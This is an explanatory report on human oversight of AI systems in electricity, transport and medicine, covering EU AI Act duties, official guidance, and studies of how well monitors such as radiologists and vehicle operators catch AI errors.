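# Who should monitor AI systems in power, transport and medicine, and what qualifications they need

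## What does monitoring a deployed AI system involve?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means watching what it does in use, judging whether its outputs are correct and safe, and stepping in when they are not. Researchers and lawmakers usually call this human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, someone has to assign it to a particular person, train that person and make sure they can act. In electricity supply, transport and medicine, a wrong output can injure people or cut off a service, and the EU's AI Act, among other rules, now requires human oversight of some AI systems used in these sectors.

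A monitor is anyone with such an assignment, whatever their job title. The deployer is the organisation, such as a utility or a hospital, that uses the AI system under its own authority. The supplier is the organisation that develops or sells the system. Sometimes one company is both deployer and supplier.

In a grid control room, for example, a forecasting tool predicts how much electricity customers will use over the coming hours. The operator, the person who runs the equipment, uses the forecast to decide which power stations to call on.

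Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). When a car's software cannot interpret a situation, it sends a question to a remote human assistant, who advises the vehicle but does not steer or brake it.

In a hospital, software analyses CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images), highlights regions that look like bleeding and attaches a probability to each. It may also move a suspicious scan up the queue. A radiologist reads the images and signs the report.

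### Advice, action and speed

The forecasting tool only provides advice, and nothing changes on the grid until the operator acts. The operator can compare the forecast with the weather and live readings from the network, and has full authority to disregard it. But the operator has to notice an error to correct it, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) makes that harder.

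Other systems run by themselves while a supervisor can interrupt them, override them or take back control. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, call this "human-on-the-loop". For high-consequence work such as restoring service, they recommend "human-in-the-loop", where the system cannot proceed without a person's approval. A good way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens if the monitor does nothing. An inattentive monitor delays a system that needs approval, but allows a system that doesn't need it to carry out its mistakes.

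Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene, such as software that balances loads on a power grid within milliseconds (Sharma and Pursiainen). Beforehand, people can still set limits that the software cannot exceed, install conventional safety devices around it and decide what it should fall back on. Afterwards, they can contain the damage, study the logs and decide whether the system should keep running.

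The same problem occurs on roads at ordinary speeds. In January 2026 a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, ran out between stopped cars, and a Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The remote assistant called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. A faster assistant would hardly have helped, because Waymo's assistants do not watch the vehicles continuously and the connection adds a delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, during which a car at 17 mph travels more than a metre.

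At Waymo, people advise the driving software and it makes the decisions, which reverses the usual arrangement. Remote assistants answer questions from the software, which can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Only a US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's staff, by contrast, can take control and drive at up to 10 mph, the company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies. When they do this, they are remote drivers, meaning people who drive a vehicle from outside it.

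When the software decides whether to ask for help, people review only the situations it flags as difficult, and they can still get those wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", which led the car to drive past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

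The CT software also does more than advise if it sorts the queue. The radiologist still decides what the report contains, but the software affects how soon each scan is read, so a patient whose bleed it failed to flag may wait longer.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that watching single outputs, such as one forecast, one scan or one answer, is only part of the work. Their framework starts with the task, which in their worked example is finding acute bleeding on a head CT. They place the software, the clinicians who use it, and the hospital's protocols and computer systems around that task. Oversight surrounds all of these and is divided into at least three layers, each of which repeats the same four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene.

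Real-time oversight means watching individual outputs as they occur, with the power to correct or stop them. Suppose the software marks a harmless calcification as a bleed. The reporting radiologist compares the mark with the image, earlier scans and what the referring doctor wrote. She considers what the error could lead to, such as an unnecessary call to the neurosurgeons, then overrides the software, corrects the draft report and logs the discrepancy. She does all this during a shift, under time pressure and with interruptions.

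Systemic oversight means checking performance over many cases to find drift, recurring errors or a need for redesign. Senior radiologists, the leads for each type of imaging, safety and quality staff and the system's designers might meet weekly or monthly. They look at alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT tickets and processing times. They check whether the calcification was a one-off or the twelfth such case since the hospital changed its scanning protocol. If there is a pattern, they can stop using the software for some patients, have the supplier retrain it, or suspend it.

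Compliance oversight means checking that the system and its users meet legal, regulatory and contractual duties. Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators compare audit findings and adverse event reports with the use that a regulator approved, rather than with local clinical preference. In Gaube and colleagues' general definition, compliance oversight works in real time, but their CT example consists of periodic audits and responses to serious incidents, which seems more realistic.

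The layers make different demands on the people in them. In the CT example they come out roughly like this:

| Layer | Knowledge | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reading head scans; the software's limits and typical errors | The images, the software's marks and scores, the patient's history | Ignore or override an output; escalate one patient's care |
| Systemic | Clinical risk, incident investigation, how the model behaves | Pooled results, logs of outputs and clinicians' responses, incident reports | Restrict or suspend the software; require updates or retraining |
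| Compliance | Regulation, auditing, safety evaluation | Audit trails, certification records, adverse-event reports | Order retraining; limit or withdraw approval; impose sanctions |

One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist who uses the software to make a diagnosis is also its real-time monitor. But it would be hard to find one person with everything in the table. The layers also depend on each other for information. If radiologists override the software without recording it, the people who review pooled results will see nothing wrong. Adding people does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

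The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Its developers tried it on four cases they wrote up themselves: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. This is decent evidence that people can use the framework to describe who does what. Nobody has yet shown that hospitals or utilities that organise oversight this way have fewer accidents.

### How AI systems fail

Staff in control rooms and hospitals have long supervised machinery, and much of that experience applies to monitoring AI systems. But some AI failures are harder to see than typical equipment failures. When a pump stops or a breaker trips, staff usually notice, and a technician can usually find the broken part. There are exceptions, such as a badly calibrated sensor, which can give believable wrong readings for months.

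The most obvious difficulty is that a wrong output can look plausible. A false mark on a CT scan has the same colour and kind of score as a correct one. Gaube and colleagues list conditions in which software that marks scans tends to underperform, including patient movement, changes left by earlier surgery and unusual anatomy. They also warn that aids meant to expose errors, such as heat maps and confidence scores, can mislead. Someone monitoring the system therefore needs independent evidence about the right answer, which for a radiologist is the image itself.

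Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the data an AI system receives no longer resemble the data it was trained on. This can happen when a hospital buys a different scanner or starts to receive a different mix of patients. It can also happen on the grid when households add solar panels and heat pumps, which change how electricity demand varies with the weather. In these cases, no component has broken and each output looks normal.

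An example with invented numbers shows why a front-line monitor may miss this. If the CT software overlooks 5% of bleeds and drift raises that to 10%, a radiologist who reads 20 scans with bleeds a month would see the software's average misses rise from one a month to two. But even without drift, chance would produce two or more misses in about one month out of four, so even an excellent radiologist could not tell from a month's scans that the software had got worse. Across 400 such scans pooled from several hospitals, the expected number of misses would rise from 20 to 40, an increase that chance would almost never produce. The misses can be pooled only if someone records the correct diagnosis next to the software's output.

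Software updates can also change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Combined with the new predictions, this feature caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive on as if they were blocking it. The behaviour appeared only with that release, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The report covers 3,067 vehicles.

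It also gives a rare dated account of systemic oversight. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers analysing a rise in such events found the cause in October. An internal safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no collisions had occurred. Eight weeks from the first known case to complete repair is fairly quick. A remote assistant answering one question at a time could not have traced the fault to a software release.

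It is unclear whether the repair worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The Austin case of 12 January also happened after the repair, but there the car had stopped and a person gave the wrong answer. Cars can therefore pass school buses for quite different reasons, and a monitor who counts only violations could not tell them apart.

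Regulators can also act before they know what caused a problem. In the same month, California barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

### Who could do the monitoring

Several groups already stand close enough to these systems to take on some of the work:

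- Operators see each output alongside the equipment it affects, and can usually act at once.
- Clinicians have the patient in front of them, with information that the software never received.
- Engineers understand the physical plant or vehicle, and the operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical processes such as substations and signals.
- Data scientists can measure error rates and separate drift from chance.
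- Safety officers investigate incidents and near misses across a whole organisation.
- Suppliers' staff know how they built the system and what each update changed, and they may see results from many customers.
- Outside auditors and regulators have no stake in the product's success, and regulators can compel changes.

Organisations do not always settle who is responsible for AI risk. At a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass around. Participants also concluded that many infrastructure companies lack the expertise they will need for AI.

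### Licences, certificates and an employer's approval

Someone has to decide whether a person is fit to monitor an AI system, and the terms for that decision are easy to confuse. A licence is permission from a public authority that a person must have to do a job. Certification is a recognised body's statement that a person has met a standard. It is often voluntary, but when rules make it compulsory, it works much like a licence. An endorsement is an addition to an existing licence that permits work with a particular system or task. An American lorry driver, for instance, needs one to carry hazardous materials.

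An employer's authorisation is its decision to let a member of staff do a particular task. Companies sometimes also call this certification. Waymo describes its Event Response Team as "certified" for more complex tasks such as coordinating with emergency services, but names no outside body that sets the standard.

In-house approval can still be demanding. The driverless-truck company Aurora requires its remote assistants to have a US driver's licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record, and to undergo drug and alcohol screening (Interiano 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). They then go through coursework, shadowing, supervised practice and skill assessments. The licence is the only one of these requirements that a public authority issues, and it certifies that the holder can drive a car, whereas Aurora's assistants cannot drive the trucks. The company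 itself judges everything specific to the job. Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for this work, so federal rules would not prevent an assistant dismissed for careless answers at one company from starting the same job at another the following week.

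## What do laws and official guidance require of the people who monitor?

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, will soon limit employers' freedom to decide who is fit to monitor AI systems that it classes as high-risk, though employers will keep much of that freedom. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign the oversight to suitable people. Neither article applies yet, and neither specifies a diploma, exam or licence. Much of the other official material on the subject is advice that companies are not legally required to follow.

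### What the design must allow a monitor to do

Suppose an electricity company uses AI software that disconnects a transformer when sensor readings suggest that it may catch fire. Article 14(4) lists what the supplier must enable the person overseeing the software to do. Going by the summary in VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, that person must be able to:

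- understand the software's capacities and limits, such as poor accuracy on older transformers
- monitor it in operation
- guard against automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fire
- disregard, override or reverse an output, for example by reconnecting the transformer
- stop the software.

The word "reverse" matters for software that acts too fast to override, because an operator can still reconnect the transformer a minute later.

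These are requirements for the design, so an employee who accepts a wrong output has not broken Article 14. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that regulators cannot verify whether the person in charge has these abilities. They can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but neither shows that the person would catch an error, and the ability fades when the software is nearly always right. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and his paper is a mathematical model of liability rather than a study of inspections. He is right that paperwork proves little, but I think the problem is easier to solve than he suggests. A company could feed false readings into a control-room simulator and count how often its staff notice.

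### What the employer must provide

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define these words, so a deployer has to work out what they mean for each job.

For the employee watching the transformer software, competence would include knowing the equipment well enough to recognise an impossible reading. A large transformer holds tonnes of oil, which cannot heat up by 40 degrees in a second, so a jump like that points to a broken sensor. Training would cover the software and its typical errors, which even an employee with decades of experience may never have seen. Authority would mean that she can keep the transformer connected without first calling a manager. Support would include enough time to check, instruments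 that don't depend on the software, and someone to call. An employee who has to handle forty other alarms at once lacks support, even if she is well trained.

Article 26(3) lets deployers decide how to use their own staff and resources to carry out the supplier's oversight measures. A deployer could give the job to the operator at the desk or to an engineer on call. But deployers must also follow the supplier's instructions for use, and VDE expects these to include competency requirements for the people the deployer appoints. A supplier could require those people to pass its own course before overseeing the software. Suppliers would then have considerable influence over who monitors their products, even though no public authority had set the qualification.

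The same paragraph leaves other EU and national duties in place. If a country already requires a qualification for a job, as Germany does for the technical supervisors of driverless vehicles, the AI Act does not replace that requirement.

Article 26 also covers some systemic oversight. Deployers must monitor how the system operates and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the supplier.

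### Which systems the duties cover

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six in critical infrastructure: safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

Whether a control room has any duties under Article 26 therefore depends on the definition of "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose, as determined by the supplier, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

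The transformer software clearly qualifies, but a tool that forecasts electricity demand is a harder case. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, an infrastructure system must directly protect physical integrity, which excludes functions that only inform or optimise. On that reading, the forecasting tool is outside Annex III. But a regulator could reach the opposite conclusion from the rule about failures, because a badly wrong forecast could contribute to a blackout, which can endanger people. The guidelines will not settle this because they are not binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

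According to the draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether an AI system is classed as high-risk, so a company cannot avoid that class by having a person approve each output.

Products such as medical devices and vehicles come under Annex I, which has two parts with very different consequences:

| AI system | Supplier's design duty (Article 14) | Deployer's staffing duty (Article 26) | Date |
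|---|---|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure | Applies directly | Applies | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Applies directly, but the Commission may limit it | Applies | 2 August 2028 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and trains (Annex I, Section B) | Only through each sector's own laws | Does not apply | Depends on the sector's laws |
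| Machinery (moved to Section B in 2026) | Only through machinery law | Does not apply | 2 August 2028 for the new machinery rules |

For medical devices, the Commission may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where device law already protects people equally well. Article 26 is not in either range, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent people to oversee a high-risk device even if the supplier's duties under the Act were reduced.

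The EU expects the laws for vehicles, aircraft and trains to eventually include requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Those articles include the design duty in Article 14, but not the staffing duty that Article 26 places on deployers. A company that ran driverless taxis in the EU would have no duty under the AI Act to give its remote assistants training or authority, so any such duty would have to come from vehicle law or national law. This seems backwards to me, given how much a remote assistant's wrong answer can matter.

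### When the duties begin

The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by sixteen months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 or 26.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Control-room equipment often stays in service for decades, so a privately owned utility could run an exempt system well into the 2040s. Retraining a model could end the exemption if regulators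 treat it as a significant change in design.

One duty already applies to every deployer, whether or not its systems are high-risk. Article 4 originally required suppliers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, roughly the knowledge that people need to use AI sensibly. Since July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", with no obligation to guarantee any individual's level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. A utility therefore has to do something, such as run a sensible course, but it complies even if one employee learns little from it. Article 26(2) is stricter because it requires the people in charge of oversight to actually have the necessary competence.

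South Korea's AI Basic Act, which is also binding, took effect in January 2026 and requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes uses in energy, healthcare and transport. This duty began earlier than the EU's, although the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The Act itself does not set qualifications for the people who supervise.

### The unfinished European standard

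Suppliers need more concrete design requirements than Article 14 gives, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to provide them. Suppliers don't have to follow it, but once the EU has formally recognised it, regulators will presume that any supplier that does follow it meets the matching legal requirements.

In February 2026, VDE expected a single document, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Human oversight has since moved to its own Part 3, while the May draft of Part 1, in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), deals with logging. DIN, the German standards institute, published the Part 3 draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and public comments closed on 7 October 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. Comments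 would then have to wait for the next version. If Part 3 takes this route, its first edition may look much like the draft.

The draft deals with several practical problems that Article 14 leaves open. DIN lists sections on how quickly a person has to react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Other sections distinguish continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review after the event, or cover testing for automation bias and training material. However, the only section devoted to competency requirements concerns people who check biometric identifications, so the standard probably doesn't specify what qualifications a control-room monitor needs.

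### Advice for operational technology

The most specific official advice for control rooms comes from cyber security and intelligence agencies. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary, as the agencies state.

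The agencies are concerned that staff who rely heavily on AI will lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This loss can go unnoticed for years because nobody needs those skills while the AI works. Staff may also misread the AI's outputs or not know how to troubleshoot it. The agencies recommend training in AI fundamentals and in threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker or a fault could cause harm. They also want written procedures for handling invalid outputs.

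Their most useful suggestion is to teach staff to check AI outputs against independent evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or temperature sensors, or their own senses. If the software reports that a pump's bearing is failing, a technician can listen to the pump and feel whether it is hot. The check works only if the evidence is independent, so a second screen showing data from the same faulty sensor does not help.

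The agencies encourage operators to ask for explanations produced by AI tools, but consider it an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for operational technology.

They also advise companies to find out what share of the software's alarms are false. Suppose a company has 2,000 machines, of which 10 are about to fail. A tool that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the healthy machines would raise about 40 false alarms, or roughly four in every five alarms. Staff could easily learn to ignore such a tool, even though it finds nearly every real fault.

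For software that directly controls equipment, the agencies recommend limiting what it can do without human involvement, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and changes in the equipment's state as triggers for human intervention. For example, a water company might let software adjust a pump within a fixed range but require a person's approval to go beyond it, to continue when a separate pressure gauge gives a conflicting reading, or to shut the pump down. The company should also decide in advance how poorly the software must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

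The agencies' bluntest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but a utility that wanted to disregard the warning would still need evidence that a model is reliable on the utility's own equipment, including in rare emergencies. General benchmarks do not provide that evidence.

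The United States may get more detailed advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In April, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced plans for a version of NIST's AI risk framework tailored to critical infrastructure. The concept note's examples of what the profile might cover include optimisation software that alerts human supervisors when its performance degrades and compliance software that keeps a human in the loop. It does not discuss what those supervisors should know or who should test them, but NIST was still inviting companies and researchers to contribute, so this could still be added. In June 2026 the concept note was the only document about the profile listed on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework is voluntary, so even a finished profile would not require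 a utility to train anyone.

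## How well can people detect the errors of an AI system that is usually right?

Rules on human oversight reduce harm only if the people they appoint notice when an AI system is wrong. In experiments, people who know the subject and can check independent evidence catch a good share of errors. But errors are usually far more common in these experiments than in daily use of a good AI system, and people are worse at noticing errors when they are rare.

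### Problems older than AI

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the difficulty of monitoring automation in process industries, where computers had taken over much of the control. Designers often regarded human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them, but left them the tasks they did not know how to automate. Operators typically had to watch the automatic controls and take over when the controls failed.

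People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. This figure is safer to use as a rule of thumb than as an exact limit. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

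Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct himself. He then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own last correction. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something is wrong.

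Bainbridge argued that monitoring can be an "impossible task". When a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions, the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. This problem is serious when the software weighs thousands of variables at once, but less serious when the person monitoring it has information that the software lacks, such as a radiologist who has read the patient's history.

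Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, according to a definition by Mosier and colleagues quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as a bleed that the CT software left unmarked. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, for example by reporting a harmless calcification as a bleed.

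### The operator who stopped watching

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking by one second, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene.

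The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The Uber operator had a driver's licence and had completed the company's three-week training programme, which taught operators to look out for jaywalkers and included practice with motorised dummies. She had since covered the same route 73 times with the software driving, and had received an award for her performance. The NTSB ruled out licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash, so a harder entry exam would probably not have prevented it.

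Her experience may even have made her less likely to notice a failure. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect fewer failures when automation rarely fails, because they stop monitoring it closely. It calls this automation complacency and lists evidence from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

Uber could have found out that its operators weren't watching the road. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, but in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the company's rule against using phones. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and installed a system that sends an alert when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for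 several seconds.

One crash cannot show how often monitors stop watching, and accident reports omit operators who brake in time. This operator also broke the rules deliberately by watching television at the wheel, rather than just losing attention. But with 18 known violations and few checks, she is unlikely to have been the only one.

### Experts and wrong advice

A radiologist has to look at every image, so she can't lose track of her work in quite the same way. But a wrong suggestion from the AI system can still change her conclusion.

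*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how well radiologists detect an AI system's errors. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

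When the suggestion was correct, all groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The very experienced were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced to be right despite wrong advice, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

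These numbers probably exaggerate the harm. They come from comparing readers' scores after wrong advice with their scores after correct advice, rather than with their scores after no advice, and correct advice may have raised their scores. A reader who chooses the wrong category also does not necessarily miss a cancer. On the other hand, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. In practice, errors would be far rarer, so readers might be less alert to them.

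In a crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn anterior cruciate ligament in the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without it. The system was right about 91% of the time. Clinicians were right 87% of the time alone and 96% with the system. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for cases like this, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

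The clinicians also caught most of the software's errors. When the software was wrong, they still reached the right diagnosis about 67% of the time, compared with about 77% when they read the same scans without its advice. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, a much smaller drop than one might expect from the mammography figures.

However, the researchers emphasised that of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with the software's help, 132 were in cases where they had been right on their own and the software was wrong. The researchers counted all 132 as automation bias. Some were probably due to chance, since people don't always give the same answer twice. In 0.8% of all readings, clinicians changed from a wrong answer to the right one even though the software was wrong, compared with 1.7% in which they changed from right to wrong.

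The groups differed considerably:

| Clinicians | Right without AI | Right with AI | Times misled per 200 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sports medicine specialists | 96.5% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| 16 sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 3.1 |
| 15 other orthopaedic clinicians | 79.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |

The third group had five to ten years of experience in general orthopaedics, while the trainees had only one to three years beyond residency, yet the trainees were misled less often. The groups are small, but this suggests that skill at the exact task the AI performs protects people more than years in the profession. A utility choosing someone to monitor transformer software would then have a reason to prefer an engineer who can diagnose transformers unaided to a more senior one who can't.

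In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) compared how nine radiologists with different levels of experience read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software. The software had marked at least one false aneurysm in half of the scans. These false marks made the readers as a whole more suspicious of an aneurysm, and the inexperienced readers also recommended more intensive follow-up. Because the study had only nine readers, it is weak evidence about how much experience helps.

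Experts can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring advice that would have helped them. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial in which AI helped inexperienced doctors find a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. Experienced doctors did not improve, possibly because they disliked the tool. Some doctors in the trial found its sound signal disturbing.

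### Does it help to know about AI?

Before the knee experiment, the clinicians learned how accurate the software was, saw examples of its correct and incorrect diagnoses, and were told not to rely on it completely, particularly when its confidence was low. The screen showed the software's confidence for each scan, yet wrong advice misled them most often in a range where the stated confidence was only 25%.

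All 20 of the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the software had misled them. Employers therefore can't find out by asking staff whether they rely too heavily on AI.

Clinicians reading chest X-rays, some of them experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers. In an experiment led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, explanations of the AI's output helped only a little. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. Predictions with explanations from a sound model raised accuracy by over four points.

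These experiments show that a short warning, a confidence score or an explanation is a poor substitute for being able to do the task, but none of them tested people with substantial training in machine learning. Someone who understands the model may still be much better at working out why it keeps failing, which is a job for systemic oversight.

*Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI, found that decision quality also depended on how intensively people verified the system's output. The knee experiment fits this pattern, since the general orthopaedic clinicians, whom the software's errors misled most often, also sped up most when using it. Their average reading time fell from 16 seconds to 9, while the specialists' stayed between 8 and 9 seconds.

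People may also agree with a machine for reasons unrelated to their ability to spot its errors. For example, agreeing can seem less risky than overruling it. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a clinician who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

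### Do people lose the skill they need?

A monitor's own ability may protect her from wrong advice, but working with AI could erode that ability. Two colonoscopy studies came to different conclusions about whether it does.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

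The fall is large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that a heavier workload could explain the drop. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

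Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the patients had also changed, and the adjusted difference was close to zero. The researchers found no lasting gain or loss of skill, but a moderate loss remains possible because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%.

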